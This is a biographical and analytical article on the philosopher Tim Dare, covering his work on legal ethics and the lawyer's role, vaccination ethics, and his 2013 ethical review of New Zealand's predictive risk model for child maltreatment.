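# Tim Dare: philosopher of law and adviser on the ethics of predictive risk modelling

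## Training in law and philosophy, and a career at the University of Auckland

Tim Dare is a New Zealand philosopher who trained and worked as a lawyer, taught philosophy at the University of Auckland, and later advised public agencies on the ethics of data. In 2012 the Ministry of Social Development (MSD), which runs New Zealand's welfare benefits, asked him to assess a model for predicting child maltreatment from government records. By then he had written about the duties of professionals, vaccination, and parents who refuse treatment for a child, and had judged proposals as a member of ethics committees.

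His work is mainly in philosophy of law, the study of what law is, where its authority comes from and how it relates to morality, and in applied ethics, which applies moral argument to particular practices such as medicine or public administration. Much of his later work concerns predictive risk modelling (PRM), which uses patterns in existing records to estimate how likely a person is to have a given outcome. In *Tread carefully with big data ethics*, Dare (2018) writes that algorithms can support decisions such as whether someone receives a loan, undergoes an extra search at a border, or gets additional health or social support.

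### Education and posts

Dare came to philosophy "more or less by accident", he says in *Helping government agencies treat people ethically*, a University of Auckland profile largely in his own words. He left school at 14, worked on shearing gangs and as a grocery storeman, and built coffins for a while. By his late teens he was bored and feared he might stack shelves for the rest of his life. His late wife Lynette helped him return to high school as an adult student. He gained University Entrance, New Zealand's qualification for university admission, in his early twenties and went to law school. He tried philosophy on the side, fell in love with it, and took a conjoint degree in law and philosophy.

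His interest in law had been practical. He had "a bit to do with the law" between leaving school and meeting Lynette, and like many young lawyers, he hoped to fight for justice. He practised only briefly, but he credits that outlook with shaping the kind of philosophy he went on to do. NZEdge's *Talking Clinical Ethics*, a short news item about one of his lectures, describes him as a barrister and solicitor of the High Court of New Zealand, the normal title in a country that admits lawyers to both branches of the profession at once.

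Dare and his family went to Canada for his graduate study. According to his profile on The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, he worked as a lawyer before his PhD in philosophy. One of his early articles, on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, appeared in *Eidos*, a Canadian journal for graduate students.

Raz was a leading defender of legal positivism, the view that what counts as law in a society depends on social facts, such as what its officials do, and not on whether the rules are morally good. A second paper by Dare, listed without a date on PhilArchive, discusses Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason to disregard certain other reasons. For example, a judge can apply a statute she still thinks unwise because her office gives her a reason not to decide the case on that ground. Lawyers who act for clients they disapprove of are in a similar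 position, and Dare's book *The Counsel of Rogues?* (2009) is about their duties.

Dare continued to write on more abstract questions alongside his applied work. In a 1994 article he examined Anthony Kronman's argument that libertarians cannot explain contracts without appealing to the fair division of wealth, which their own theory forbids. Kronman reasoned that contracts bind only if people enter them voluntarily, and that deciding what counts as voluntary already involves deciding how to distribute advantages between the parties. In 2010 Dare turned to an objection that Ronald Dworkin had raised against positivism. Positivists hold that the tests for valid law consist in a practice that officials share, which implies that judges should agree on those tests. Dworkin argued that in hard cases judges disagree about the tests themselves, not just about whether a given rule passes them. The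 objection also matters for other institutions whose authority is meant to rest on agreed procedure, because people may disagree about the procedure itself.

Dare spent his teaching career at Auckland. According to NZEdge, he was both associate professor and chair of the philosophy department at some point after his book came out. He was still an associate professor when MSD published his ethical review, *Predictive risk modelling and child maltreatment* (2013). His University of Auckland profile lists him as professor and dates from around 2019, when he was leading a funded research project on predictive modelling in social policy.

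He appears to have since left the permanent staff. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists him as a part-time member of the Auckland faculty, but the University of Auckland's *2026 Calendar* does not list him among its philosophers or emeritus professors.

### Ethics committees

Dare has served on local and national ethics committees, some concerned with research and others with patient care.

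A research ethics committee can approve a proposed study, ask the researchers to change its design, or refuse approval. Its members consider how the study could harm participants, whether the likely knowledge justifies that risk, whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to, and who will see their information. In New Zealand, the *Operational Standard for Ethics Committees* (2001), which replaced a national standard of 1996, set out the principles for these committees. It covered "innovative practice" as well as research, so a doctor trying a new procedure could come under the same kind of scrutiny as a scientist running a trial.

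Dare chaired the ethics committee of the Health Research Council, a public body that funds health research. Most applicants for funding work at institutions with their own ethics committees. Since 1991, the national committee has reviewed applications where the local committee falls short of the required standard. According to the Health Research Council (2026), the committee now meets three or four times a year, needs four members present to do business, and reports to the Council. Its members include a lawyer, a biologist, several health researchers and designated Māori representatives. Such a group cannot settle a question by deferring to one profession's expertise, and a philosopher who chairs it has to help people reach a decision when they may not share a starting point. Dare had held the post not long before the 2013 review, and the review's library entry lists it as his credential.

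Clinical ethics committees in hospitals consider the treatment of particular patients, such as whether to continue treatment that seems futile, or what to do when a family rejects the medical team's advice. They usually advise and leave the decision to the clinicians, the patient or, in the last resort, a court. Dare defended these committees against a published critique in a keynote lecture at Washington and Lee University in Virginia.

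Dare has also studied whether doctors tell patients about expensive drugs that the public system will not pay for. Australian researchers had found that many cancer specialists did not. Withholding the information might spare a family distress or debt, but it also takes a decision out of the patient's hands, which ethicists call paternalism. The findings surprised Dare and four colleagues, who put a version of the Australian study's scenarios to doctors in New Zealand. In a 2010 paper, they reported that doctors in the two countries were about equally willing to prescribe the drugs: between 73% and 99% in New Zealand, depending on the scenario, and between 72% and 94% in Australia. On other points, the New Zealand answers were very different. Answers to imagined cases are weak evidence of what doctors do in practice, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that doctors everywhere share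 the Australian pattern.

Dare's committee work prepared him for part of what MSD wanted. Research reviewers are used to weighing a benefit to many people against a risk to a few, and to asking whether a better design would reduce the risk. But the proposed model would use information about families who had not agreed to it, whereas people can normally decline to join a medical trial.

### Vaccination and parents who refuse treatment

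Two of Dare's subjects in medical ethics, like predictive modelling, raise the question of when a state may interfere with a family because of a harm that might never happen.

He took up vaccination first. In *Mass Immunisation Programmes*, Dare (1998) notes that philosophers had written little about immunisation and tries to open up the subject. Most countries promote immunisation, but their policies differ in detail, and he uses those details to introduce a range of problems that he does not claim to settle. He does argue that states should have policies in favour of immunisation, and he offers a view on what follows once a state accepts that.

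Vaccination policies range from public advice to legal compulsion, and a good argument for advice may not justify compulsion. Britain makes no vaccine mandatory, while many American states require vaccination but let parents opt out for non-medical reasons. Under a common liberal principle, a state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, but this principle is hard to apply to vaccination. The World Health Organization recommends that 95% of children have the measles vaccine, because at that level the disease cannot spread easily and even those too young or too ill to be vaccinated are protected. One more unvaccinated child then adds almost nothing to anyone's risk, but the risk grows if many families make the same choice. A government that waited for proof that a particular refusal would injure a particular person would therefore hardly ever act, while one that acts sooner will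 restrict many parents whose children would never have infected anyone.

Supporters of compulsion often appeal to fairness at this point. A family that refuses vaccination still enjoys the protection that other people's vaccinations provide, and leaves the small risk of side effects to them. This is a respectable argument, but it is about sharing burdens rather than harm, and it will not persuade a parent who sincerely believes the vaccine is dangerous.

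Dare returned to that parent in 2013, in a paper on whether disagreement over vaccination is "deep" or merely complex. A complex dispute involves many questions and a lot of evidence, but patient argument could in principle resolve it. Dare takes the idea of deep disagreement from the American philosopher Robert Fogelin and others. In a deep disagreement, the two sides lack the shared commitments that argument requires, so each can reason well from its own premises without persuading the other. Dare argues that significant parts of the vaccination debate are deep disagreements.

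Dare thinks that recognising the depth of a dispute can do some good, though some writers find deep disagreement alarming because they think only pressure remains when argument fails. Recognising it may change our moral judgement of the people on the other side, who need not be stupid or careless. It may also show where the duty to keep giving and answering arguments ends, and it gives both sides a motive to look for another way forward. How much this helps depends on how much of the dispute is deep. Much opposition to vaccines rests on factual errors that evidence can correct, such as the belief that the measles vaccine causes autism. A health official who decided too early that parents couldn't be persuaded would be giving up on some who might have listened.

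Dare's later paper casts doubt on whether better information alone will persuade everyone. This does not undermine the case for a pro-immunisation policy, because there can be good reasons for a policy even if some of the people it affects will never accept them.

In 2009 Dare wrote about parents who refuse medical treatment for their child. In such cases doctors can usually identify the child at risk and predict the likely effects of the illness, which makes the case for intervening easier to state. But parents have a strong claim to decide how their children live, and he examined the basis of that claim and how far it extends in medicine.

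The conventional test, in textbooks, professional guidelines and the law, is the best interests of the child. Read strictly, it is very demanding, since few parents do what is best for their child in every decision and nobody thinks the state should correct them each time. Some ethicists therefore prefer a harm threshold, under which a court may overrule parents only if their choice would expose the child to sufficiently serious harm. Critics reply that this casts parents as wrongdoers, that it covers too narrow a range of cases, and that "sufficiently serious" is no more definite than "best". Other ethicists start from the parents' autonomy and ask what limits it should have. There are at least nine such frameworks.

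Whichever test a court adopts, it has to apply that test to probabilities. Suppose that three in ten children with some disease will die without a certain treatment, that the treatment would save all three, and that nobody can tell in advance which children they are. A court that overrides the parents in all ten cases saves three lives, but forces treatment on seven children who would have survived without it. Most people would accept this if the treatment were mild, but they might hesitate if it were painful and did lasting damage, or if only three in a thousand children would die without it. So a court needs to know how likely the harm is, how grave it would be, what harm the intervention itself would do to the child and the family, and whether something less drastic would work.

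Dare also wrote about the burden of proof in general terms, in a 2008 paper with the philosopher Justine Kingsbury. On their account, a party has the burden of proof if it is rationally required to provide evidence for its position, and its burden is heavier if it must provide better evidence than the other party. Many writers assume that nearly every argument has an uneven burden, so that one side wins by default if the other fails to make its case. Dare and Kingsbury ask when an uneven burden is legitimate. Where the burden falls can decide a dispute over a child's treatment, because doubt favours the parents if the state must prove that refusing treatment is dangerous, but favours the doctors if the parents must prove that refusal is safe.

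## The defence of the lawyer's role

Dare's best-known work is about the ethics of lawyers. He states the problem in the words of the Victorian historian Thomas Macaulay, who asked whether a man may put on a wig and a band and do for a guinea what he would otherwise think it "wicked and infamous to do for an empire". In *The Counsel of Rogues?*, Dare (2009) answers yes, but argues that lawyers have less licence than their critics suppose.

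### The standard conception and the charges against it

Dare defends what philosophers call the standard conception of the lawyer's role. On this view, lawyers owe their clients special duties, which can permit or even require acts that would otherwise be wrong. Writers usually divide the view into three principles. Partisanship is the duty to advance the client's interests by any lawful means. Neutrality is the duty to do so with equal diligence whatever the lawyer thinks of the client, the client's aims or the lawful means of achieving them. Non-accountability means that a lawyer who fulfils both duties has done nothing morally wrong, even if the result is bad.

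*Are Lawyers Immoral?* (2012), a blog post on the book's opening chapters, covers five criticisms that Dare addresses. The simplest is that the standard conception leads to bad results. Dare's example is the trial that followed the Triangle Shirtwaist fire in New York, which killed 146 workers. The factory's owners were charged with manslaughter for allegedly shutting the doors during working hours. Their lawyer, Max Steuer, undermined a survivor's testimony and secured an acquittal. The cross-examination won him praise, although most commentators think the owners had shut the doors.

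Other charges concern the role's effect on lawyers. The philosopher Gerald Postema argues that lawyers who identify with their role evade their freedom and responsibility to shape their own lives. Neutrality might also become a habit that a lawyer cannot drop at home. Dare's example is the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who cannot step outside his duties, with tragic results. The habit could also make lawyers worse at their job, since a lawyer drafting a will for a client who wants to be fair to the children has to understand what the client means by fairness. Acting against their own convictions may demoralise lawyers and lower the public's opinion of them.

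Dare (1998), in *Virtue Ethics and Legal Ethics*, replies to Postema that lawyers who see the moral reasons for their role need not become blind to its costs. If they judge a case differently from an outsider, they may have understood better what the role is for. Dare is predicting how lawyers will think and feel, and only evidence from practising lawyers could confirm this. His answer to the charge about bad results is instead an argument about law itself.

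### Law as a settlement among people who disagree

In a free society, reasonable people hold conflicting religious and moral views, and discussion will not bring them all to agree. The argument starts from this fact, which the political philosopher John Rawls put at the centre of his later work. People who disagree in this way still have to live under common rules about property, marriage and punishment. They may never agree on the right outcome of every dispute, but they can often agree on a fair procedure for settling disputes. Those who lose under such a procedure have reason to accept the result if their views were taken seriously and their neighbours' preferences were not simply imposed on them.

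Budai (2025), in *Gyakorlati okosság a jogászi praxisban*, a Hungarian article on practical wisdom in legal practice, relates an example from Dare's book. Two people who cannot persuade each other which plan to follow toss a coin. The result gives both a reason to follow the winner's plan that does not depend on the plan's merits, so the loser can act on it while still thinking the plan a mistake. Budai notes that this is close to Raz's theory of authority. Legislators, unlike a coin, should weigh the competing views before they decide. But once they have decided, people who voted the other way can obey the law for the same kind of reason.

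Modern law is too complicated for most people to use alone, so in practice lawyers control access to it. If a lawyer refuses to help a client do something lawful because she disapproves of it, the client loses a right that the community has granted, and the lawyer's opinion prevails even though it failed to win in public debate. Dare thinks such a refusal is also confused. People adopt public procedures because private judgement cannot settle their disputes, so it makes little sense to let private judgement overrule those procedures whenever the two conflict.

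He tests this on a case that David Luban, a leading critic of the standard conception, took from a study of a small New England town. An out-of-town developer bought the building that housed an artists' cooperative, a source of local pride. A lawyer new to the town did the legal work for raising the rent, and the cooperative eventually moved out and disbanded. The town's older lawyers thought a real professional would have restrained the client for the good of the community. The philosophers Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley also thought the lawyer had fallen short of ordinary morality.

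Dare imagines how such a town might have come by its property law. Some residents think that a group which brings the town credit acquires a claim to its building, while others think that the building belongs to whoever paid for it and registered the title. After careful debate they adopt something close to the second view, with concessions such as a period of notice for tenants. He then supposes that many of the town's lawyers were on the losing side, and that they now refuse to act for owners or lecture them on the wickedness of the system. These lawyers revive the dispute that the law had settled, and owners have to worry about which lawyer they will get. Dare calls this "spectacular moral arrogance". The phrase suits the refusals better than the lectures, because an owner who has listened to a lawyer's moral objections can still insist on the eviction.

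Dare relies on Rawls's distinction between justifying a practice and justifying an act within it, so his defence does not try to justify each eviction separately. In one of Rawls's examples, people may debate whether baseball would be better with four strikes, but a batter who has had three cannot ask for another by arguing that it would be best on this occasion. Similarly, Sutherland (2016) explains in *A Defence of the Standard Conception of Adversary Advocacy* that we can use ordinary moral argument to decide what legal institutions to have and what duties to attach to the roles in them, but people in those roles may not reopen the argument case by case.

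The defence then depends on whether the institution deserves support. Dare says only that the property law in the cooperative's case does not seem patently unacceptable. This is an undemanding standard, but some legal systems have failed to meet it, and lawyers who serve them cannot use his defence.

### Mere-zeal and hyper-zeal

This argument supports only part of what writers usually mean by partisanship. If lawyers matter because they give people access to their rights, the argument justifies only helping clients to establish and exercise those rights. Dare marks this limit with the two terms in the title of his article *Mere-Zeal, Hyper-Zeal and the Ethical Obligations of Lawyers* (2004). A merely zealous lawyer secures the client's legal rights, while a hyper-zealous lawyer pursues every advantage that can be got from the law.

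*Zabella v Pakel*, which an American federal appeals court decided in 1957, is a favourite example in this debate. The defendant had borrowed money when he was in need and had not repaid it. By the time the lender sued, the defendant was wealthy and the lender was destitute. The defendant won because the time limit for enforcing the debt had passed.

A defence based on lapse of time is a legal right, even if many people would say that a decent man would have paid. Legislatures have reasons for granting it, such as the difficulty of judging old claims once records and witnesses have gone. Budai reports that Dare counts such a plea as mere-zeal, even when a lawyer makes it for a rich client against a poor creditor. Only the client can decide to waive the defence, since the client would have to pay the debt if the lawyer quietly left it out.

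Now suppose the debt was recent, so the borrower had no such defence. His lawyer might keep asking for adjournments, or demand unnecessary documents, until the lender ran out of money and dropped the claim. This might serve the borrower's interests well, and each step might comply with the rules. Dare would still call it hyper-zeal, because the delay makes it harder for a court to determine the parties' rights. Lawyers have special permissions because they work within a system for settling rights, so their role cannot permit them to obstruct that system.

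Even sympathetic readers have doubts about this distinction. Sutherland, who builds on much of Dare's argument, objects that hyper-zeal is hard to tell from mere-zeal if it stays within the law, and that professional codes already forbid it if it breaks the law. He gives the example of a custody dispute in which one parent has recovered from drug addiction. He argues that the addiction is relevant and the judge should decide how much it matters, even if a lawyer who brings it up seems to be playing a dirty trick. Duncan Webb, who reviewed the book, thinks the real question is who decides what a client is entitled to. When the other side demands documents, for instance, the client's own lawyer has to judge which are confidential.

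Dare's test gives a sensible answer in the custody case, because evidence about the addiction helps the court to settle the parents' claims. The test is harder to apply to procedure, because adjournments and requests for documents are also rights, and a lawyer can tell their proper use from abuse only by asking what they are for. Dare's lawyers therefore still need a good deal of judgement about the purpose of legal rules, though not about how their clients ought to live.

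### Why clients need a public code

Judgement is central to virtue ethics, which evaluates conduct by looking first at the character of the person acting. Aristotle held that general rules cannot settle every case, and that people need practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, to see what to do. In *The Lost Lawyer* (1993), Anthony Kronman of Yale drew on this idea to revive the ideal of the wise "lawyer-statesman". Dare thinks this ideal suits lawyers badly.

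Dare begins with an extreme version, from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who compared moral experts to skilled drivers and chess masters, who start out with rules but end by responding without deliberation. He replies that a driver can take a bend well without being able to explain how, but in ethics people must be able to give their reasons and let others question them. A moral expert who could not do this would have lost something essential. This reply does not apply to Kronman or Postema, because practical wisdom in Aristotle's sense draws on principles as well as judgement.

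Dare answers them by appealing to the client's position. People consult lawyers about things that matter greatly to them, such as a home or the custody of a child. They lack the expertise to tell whether the lawyer's work is any good, and they usually know almost nothing about the lawyer as a person. Dare compares the process to a black box, in which the client hands in a problem and it comes out transformed. A second opinion is just as opaque to the client. We normally make ourselves this vulnerable only to friends and relatives, whose characters we know.

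A published professional code makes up for some of the missing knowledge. Clients cannot inspect a stranger's character, but they can at least know which values will guide their lawyer if all lawyers follow the same rules and put them ahead of their private morality. Clients would lose this assurance if a lawyer might "have a fit of courage" and sacrifice their interests to the good of the law. Dare thinks the client's vulnerability also explains much of what such codes contain, such as the duties of good faith and care, which require lawyers to treat a client somewhat as a friend would.

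The argument supports having a code more strongly than it supports the claim that character does not matter. Clients who cannot judge the quality of a lawyer's work also cannot check whether the lawyer is following the code, so they have to hope the lawyer is honest. The Australian scholar Reid Mortensen, whose criticism Budai reports, adds that Dare treats virtues as moral opinions, when they are qualities such as sympathy and detachment. Sympathy helps a lawyer stand by a client, and detachment helps her see what the client is entitled to, so she may need both to do what Dare asks.

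Oakley and Cocking's own theory is closer to Dare's than their remarks about the cooperative suggest. In a 2001 book they argue that lawyers should follow an ideal of the good lawyer rather than simply ask what a good person would do. They accept that the role's demands usually override private conscience, but make an exception for serious injustice. On their account, an insurance lawyer does wrong by dragging out a blameless accident victim's claim or making it more expensive. Dare would agree, because this is hyper-zeal. They are more likely to disagree with him about cases like *Zabella*, where the lawyer only asserts a right but the result may be seriously unjust.

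### Atticus Finch

Admirers of virtue ethics often point to Atticus Finch, the lawyer in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird* (1960). In Alabama in the 1930s, a court appoints Atticus to defend Tom Robinson, a black man accused of raping a white woman, Mayella Ewell. Atticus takes the task seriously, although the neighbours taunt him and his children for it. Atticus shows that the attacker led with his left hand and could use both arms, while Robinson's left arm is useless because a cotton gin once mangled it. The jury convicts Robinson anyway.

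*Lawyers, Ethics, and To Kill a Mockingbird* (Dare 2001) starts from a dispute between two American legal scholars. Thomas Shaffer thought Atticus Finch showed that character matters more in a lawyer than principles do. Monroe Freedman thought him a poor model, because he was a legislator and community leader in a segregated society, lived passively with its injustice, and admitted he had hoped never to get a case like Tom Robinson's. Dare points out that both men settle the question by asking what sort of person Atticus was, and he thinks neither has him quite right.

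Dare's reading depends on what Atticus does at the end of the novel. Mayella's father, Bob Ewell, attacks Atticus's children, and their reclusive neighbour Boo Radley kills him while rescuing them. The sheriff proposes to say that Ewell fell on his own knife, and Atticus goes along with this to spare Boo a trial. Writers such as Shaffer think Atticus shows practical wisdom in recognising that the rules would do harm and setting them aside. Dare suggests that he is a tragic figure who, faced with a possible tragedy in Boo's case, abandons the commitment to law that had been central to his character. On this view, readers should learn the value of the rules he abandons.

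An earlier paper by Dare took its title from the novel's phrase "the secret courts of men's hearts", where Tom Robinson never had a chance. The phrase also fits Boo's case. Atticus and the sheriff have a far better motive than the jurors, but they too decide a man's fate privately, on grounds that nobody else can examine. The scene is a limited guide to lawyers' duties, because Boo is not Atticus's client and Atticus acts as a grateful father and neighbour.

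Lee's *Go Set a Watchman*, which she wrote before *To Kill a Mockingbird*, came out in 2015. In it, Atticus is a segregationist who tries to slow civil rights reform. Dare responded in a 2023 chapter, asking in its title whether Atticus defended Jim Crow, the laws that enforced segregation. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, places the chapter in the debate about how to view Atticus in light of the second book.

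The darker Atticus gives Dare little reason to revise his earlier reading, which never required Atticus to be a good man. This Atticus is a bigger problem for Shaffer. But the question in the title is awkward for Dare's defence of the lawyer's role. The law of Jim Crow Alabama was not a settlement among everyone who lived under it, because the state kept most of its black citizens from voting. Dare's argument can easily support the defence of Tom Robinson, who had a right to a fair trial, but it gives much less support to a lawyer who helped a white client enforce segregation.

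### Rival defences and further objections

W. Bradley Wendel, an American law professor, reaches conclusions close to Dare's for different reasons. Dare justifies the lawyer's role in ordinary moral terms, but only at the level of the institution. In *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law* (2010), Wendel treats legal ethics as part of political morality, which has its own standards, such as legitimacy, and he thinks ordinary morality is the wrong standard for a lawyer's conduct. Like Dare, he separates a client's legal entitlements from the client's wider interests, and Sutherland finds Wendel's distinction no easier to apply than Dare's.

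In some ways Wendel asks more of lawyers. In *Lawyers as Quasi-Public Actors*, he argues that they may not keep pushing the law's limits until a penalty becomes likely. They must follow what the law actually means, and they have less room for creative argument outside court, where no opposing lawyer or judge can correct them. He also gives reasons to doubt that justice will emerge if each lawyer simply serves a client: one side may have far more money, courts may be overworked, and many people cannot get a lawyer.

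Dare's limit on zeal deals with part of this, since it rules out wearing down a poorer opponent. It does not help someone who cannot afford a lawyer, although a theory that values lawyers for giving people access to their rights seems to imply that everyone should have one. Wendel takes the more modest view that lawyers have a responsibility to do some unpaid work for people who cannot pay, even if nobody enforces it.

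In a critique of Wendel, William Simon (2015) objects that Wendel and several other theorists, including Dare, subordinate justice to the needs of social order. Simon thinks lawyers should do whatever is likely to promote justice in the circumstances of the case. Sutherland finds a reply in Dare's book. In a broadly democratic society, even an unjust law comes from a legitimate process, and living together requires people to acquiesce in it, though not to defer to it. A lawyer who objects can campaign for reform outside the client's case. This reply is reasonable for time limits on debts, but less convincing when the injustice falls on people with little chance of changing the law, such as children or prisoners.

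Daniel Markovits raises a more personal objection. In *A Modern Legal Ethics* (2008), he argues that advocates have to lie and cheat by ordinary standards, because they assert things they do not believe and use legal rules in ways that may defeat the rules' purpose. He accepts that a legal system may need people to do this, but denies that this need can restore their integrity, which depends on being the author of one's own actions.

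Dare answers that limiting lawyers' zeal removes much of the cheating from the role. On integrity, he says that lawyers can reflect on their role instead of passively receiving professional norms. They can see why the role deserves support and keep private views that differ from their clients'. The legal scholar Alice Woolley agrees with him, arguing that lawyers have nothing to excuse if their role has a sound moral justification.

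### Roles in general

The dispute about lawyers is partly about whether any role can change what a person ought to do. According to Wendel in Jotwell, Arthur Applbaum held that social roles and professional rules do not relieve lawyers of having to justify their actions in ordinary moral terms. Dare accepts that the institution needs such a justification, but not that each act within it does. In a 2016 article, he asks how roles of any kind make a moral difference.

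A role might affect someone's duties only by changing her circumstances. On this view, a lifeguard must attempt a rescue because she is close by and swims well, and a passer-by with the same skill would have the same duty. Alternatively, the role itself might give her a reason to act that she would not otherwise have. Dare's defence of lawyers depends on roles giving reasons of this second kind, because the borrower's lawyer in *Zabella* has a duty to help him avoid his debt that a friend would not have.

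*Perspectives in Role Ethics* (2019), which Dare edited with his Auckland colleague Christine Swanton, extends the study of roles beyond the professions. According to the summary on PhilPeople, analytic moral philosophers have paid roles little attention, although our moral lives would be unrecognisable without them. The editors want to connect roles with virtue as well as with reasons and obligations. Swanton is a leading virtue ethicist, so the book brings together approaches that Dare had set against each other in his work on lawyers.

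The title of Dare's own chapter, "Roles all the way down", suggests that people always act in some role. If so, when Macaulay's barrister takes off his wig, he returns to his duties as a father, neighbour or citizen rather than to plain morality. Those roles would need a different defence from the lawyer's. Legislatures and professional bodies can rewrite lawyers' duties that work badly, whereas nobody designed the role of parent or friend as part of a fair procedure for settling disputes.

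## The New Zealand review of a model predicting child maltreatment, 2012 to 2015

Dare's largest piece of applied work began when the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) asked whether the records it already held could be used to identify the young children most likely to suffer abuse or neglect. Economists at the University of Auckland built a model to find out, and Dare's ethical review of it followed in September 2013.

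### How the model worked

In *Vulnerable Children*, Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues (2012) linked benefit system records with those of Child, Youth and Family (CYF), the state's child protection agency. Their data covered 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006 whose families had started a period on a benefit before the child turned two. The model estimated each child's chance of having a substantiated finding by age five, meaning an official decision by child protection staff that the child had been neglected or emotionally, physically or sexually abused.

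The researchers looked for patterns in 70% of the sample and tested the resulting model on the other 30%. They constructed 224 possible predictors, such as the caregiver's age and any contact the caregiver had with child protection services as a child, and used a statistical procedure to select 132 of them. These predictors need not be causes of maltreatment. The model produced a new score at the start of every benefit spell. A new spell began whenever a partner joined or left the household or the child moved to another caregiver, so a child's score could rise or fall.

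The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random child with a substantiated finding of maltreatment above a random child without one. This model's AUC was about 76%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. By age five, 48% of the children in the top tenth of predicted risk had a substantiated finding, compared with about 2% in the bottom tenth. The AUC was 79% for a version that predicted neglect alone, but only 68% for one that predicted physical or sexual abuse.

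The researchers suggested offering intensive help to the top two tenths. By their estimate, 5.4% of all New Zealand children had a finding by age five, and the flagged group would make up 5% of all children and include 37% of those with findings. For 100,000 children, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Finding by age five | No finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
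| Not flagged | 3,400 | 91,600 | 95,000 |
| Total | 5,400 | 94,600 | 100,000 |

Dare gives the "false positive rate" as 63%. This is the share of flagged children who had no finding, and it differs from the table's 60% only because the published percentages are rounded. Statisticians normally use the term for the share of all children without a finding whom the model flags, which is about 3% here. The 63% matters more to a social worker with a list of flagged children, because nearly two in three of them will have no finding by age five. Some will have one later. In the top tenth of risk, the share with a finding rises from 48% by age five to slightly more than half by age seven.

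The team also estimated the effect of offering help, assuming the 46% reduction in maltreatment found in a trial of the Nurse Family Partnership, an American home-visiting programme. If half the families accepted, 280 fewer children from each year's intake would have findings of maltreatment, at a cost of about $48,000 per child. For the top tenth alone, the team put the cost at $32,000, but it seems to have swapped the number of cases avoided with the number remaining. A 46% cut in 341 expected cases avoids 157 of them, not 184, which raises the cost to about $37,000. Dare repeats the lower figure because he took the team's technical claims as given.

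### Dare's reasoning

Dare starts from the long history of child protection, in which every method has missed some children in danger and disrupted some families who would never have harmed anyone. He concludes that the model's drawbacks and benefits must be compared with those of other ways of making the same decisions. On the evidence he cites, statistical tools predict harm to children better than professional judgement does, so he concentrates on limiting the damage from the model's mistakes.

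This comparison is less favourable to families that no one had worried about, who would not have been visited at all without the model. Dare wanted doctors, nurses and social workers to go on referring children as before, partly because the model would miss families who had little contact with the state, so the model's mistakes would be added to those of the professionals.

Some critics would have preferred better services for everyone. Dare replies that most of the money would then go to families whose children were at no special risk, and that a programme intensive enough to prevent abuse would intrude on them needlessly. He recommends keeping the existing universal services and adding targeted help.

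Dare weighs rights alongside consequences, professional duties and the community's interest in fair and efficient institutions. Many philosophers hold instead that rights override appeals to the general good. Dare declines to rank rights first because in this case a parent's right to privacy may conflict with a child's right to protection, and a rule that rights come first cannot decide between them. But this conflict does not fully justify his approach, since someone could balance one right against the other and still refuse to limit either to save public money.

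Dare accepts that governments may act on probabilities, citing his vaccination paper, but he opposes compulsion here. He distinguishes a 48% risk of maltreatment from the standard in civil cases, where a court can restrict people's liberty if it finds a claim more likely than not. He points out that the court is deciding whether a wrong has already happened, after hearing both sides, whereas parents with a high score may have done nothing. He adds that compulsion can drive families away from help, as when the parents of three-year-old Liam Williams-Holloway took him into hiding to stop doctors treating his cancer.

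For a more systematic test, Dare used principles adapted from medical screening. In 1968 the World Health Organization published ten principles, by Wilson and Jungner, for deciding when to screen apparently healthy people for disease. A group that included Vaithianathan had later adapted them to predictive modelling. The adapted principles cover such things as whether the problem is important, whether the model is accurate enough, and whether there is time to act. Dare thought the model met most of them comfortably. He was less sure that effective help existed, that services could deliver it, and that the public would accept the model.

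Dare thinks screening must lead to effective help because screening itself imposes burdens, and some benefit has to make up for them. He doubts that the wrong of knowing about a need and not meeting it is a reason against screening, since children in danger are no better off if nobody knows about them. To make up for the burdens, the help need not be a complete cure, but it must do more good than the screening does harm. Even by this standard the evidence was mixed. Early Start, a New Zealand home-visiting programme, reduced parents' reports of harsh punishment but not families' recorded contacts with CYF. Dare gives weight to stronger evidence that home visits improve parenting, which might benefit even families the model had wrongly flagged.

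Screening for prostate cancer with the PSA blood test seemed to meet the original principles, yet many medical bodies now advise against offering it routinely. Dare cites an American estimate that if doctors regularly test 1,000 men aged 55 to 69 for ten years, 100 to 120 of them have a biopsy because of a false positive, about 50 suffer complications from treatment, and testing prevents at most one death from the disease. The PSA test has an AUC of 67%, lower than the model's, and about 75% of men above the usual threshold do not have cancer.

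Dare expected an offer of family support to do far less harm than a biopsy, which is plausible if families can really refuse it. But a flagged family is worse off in one respect than a man with a worrying test result, because a biopsy can show that he has no cancer while, as Dare recognises, no equivalent test can show whether a child will come to harm.

### Consent, confidentiality and the verdict

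The model used information that parents had given for other purposes. Benefit application forms mentioned the "care and protection needs of children", so one could argue that applicants had consented. Dare was reluctant to rely on this argument. People who need money for their children can hardly negotiate the terms, and they were unlikely to realise that their answers might feed a risk score. Birth records, which MSD hoped to add, posed a further problem because parents have to register a birth.

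Dare argues that confidentiality has limits. He cites David Luban and his own 2009 book on lawyers for a common defence of professional secrecy, that a nearly absolute rule has good consequences because clients would not speak frankly without it. He points to professional codes that let doctors and social workers disclose a confidence to protect someone from serious harm. These exceptions usually concern a person whom the professional already believes to be in danger, whereas the model would have to search the records of thousands of families to find out who might be.

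Dare concluded that the model was ethically justified provided that MSD addressed 17 recommendations. He said that families should be free to refuse help. Only senior, trained staff should see the results, and they should see no more detail than they need, perhaps only a list of names. Staff should remember that these parents have done nothing wrong, and should offer support rather than punishment. Experienced social workers should use their own judgement in deciding how to respond.

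The recommendations do not specify what staff may conclude from a family's refusal, although it could easily look suspicious. They also omit the 2012 report's proposal to help families understand and appeal the process.

### The outside reviewers

Dare was connected to the project he was reviewing. Vaithianathan and colleagues list him as the ethics member of the 2012 team, and their report had already concluded that the ethical issues were not an insurmountable barrier. MSD sent his review to three outside ethicists, who all supported it.

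David Archard, of Queen's University Belfast, praised Dare's review without significant reservations. He noted that its method was broadly consequentialist, and that the moral drawbacks would matter more if the model proved less accurate or early help less effective than Dare assumed. He also found the comparison with breaches of confidentiality in emergencies a little forced. Dare replied in a footnote that credible risks to identifiable children might be enough to support the comparison.

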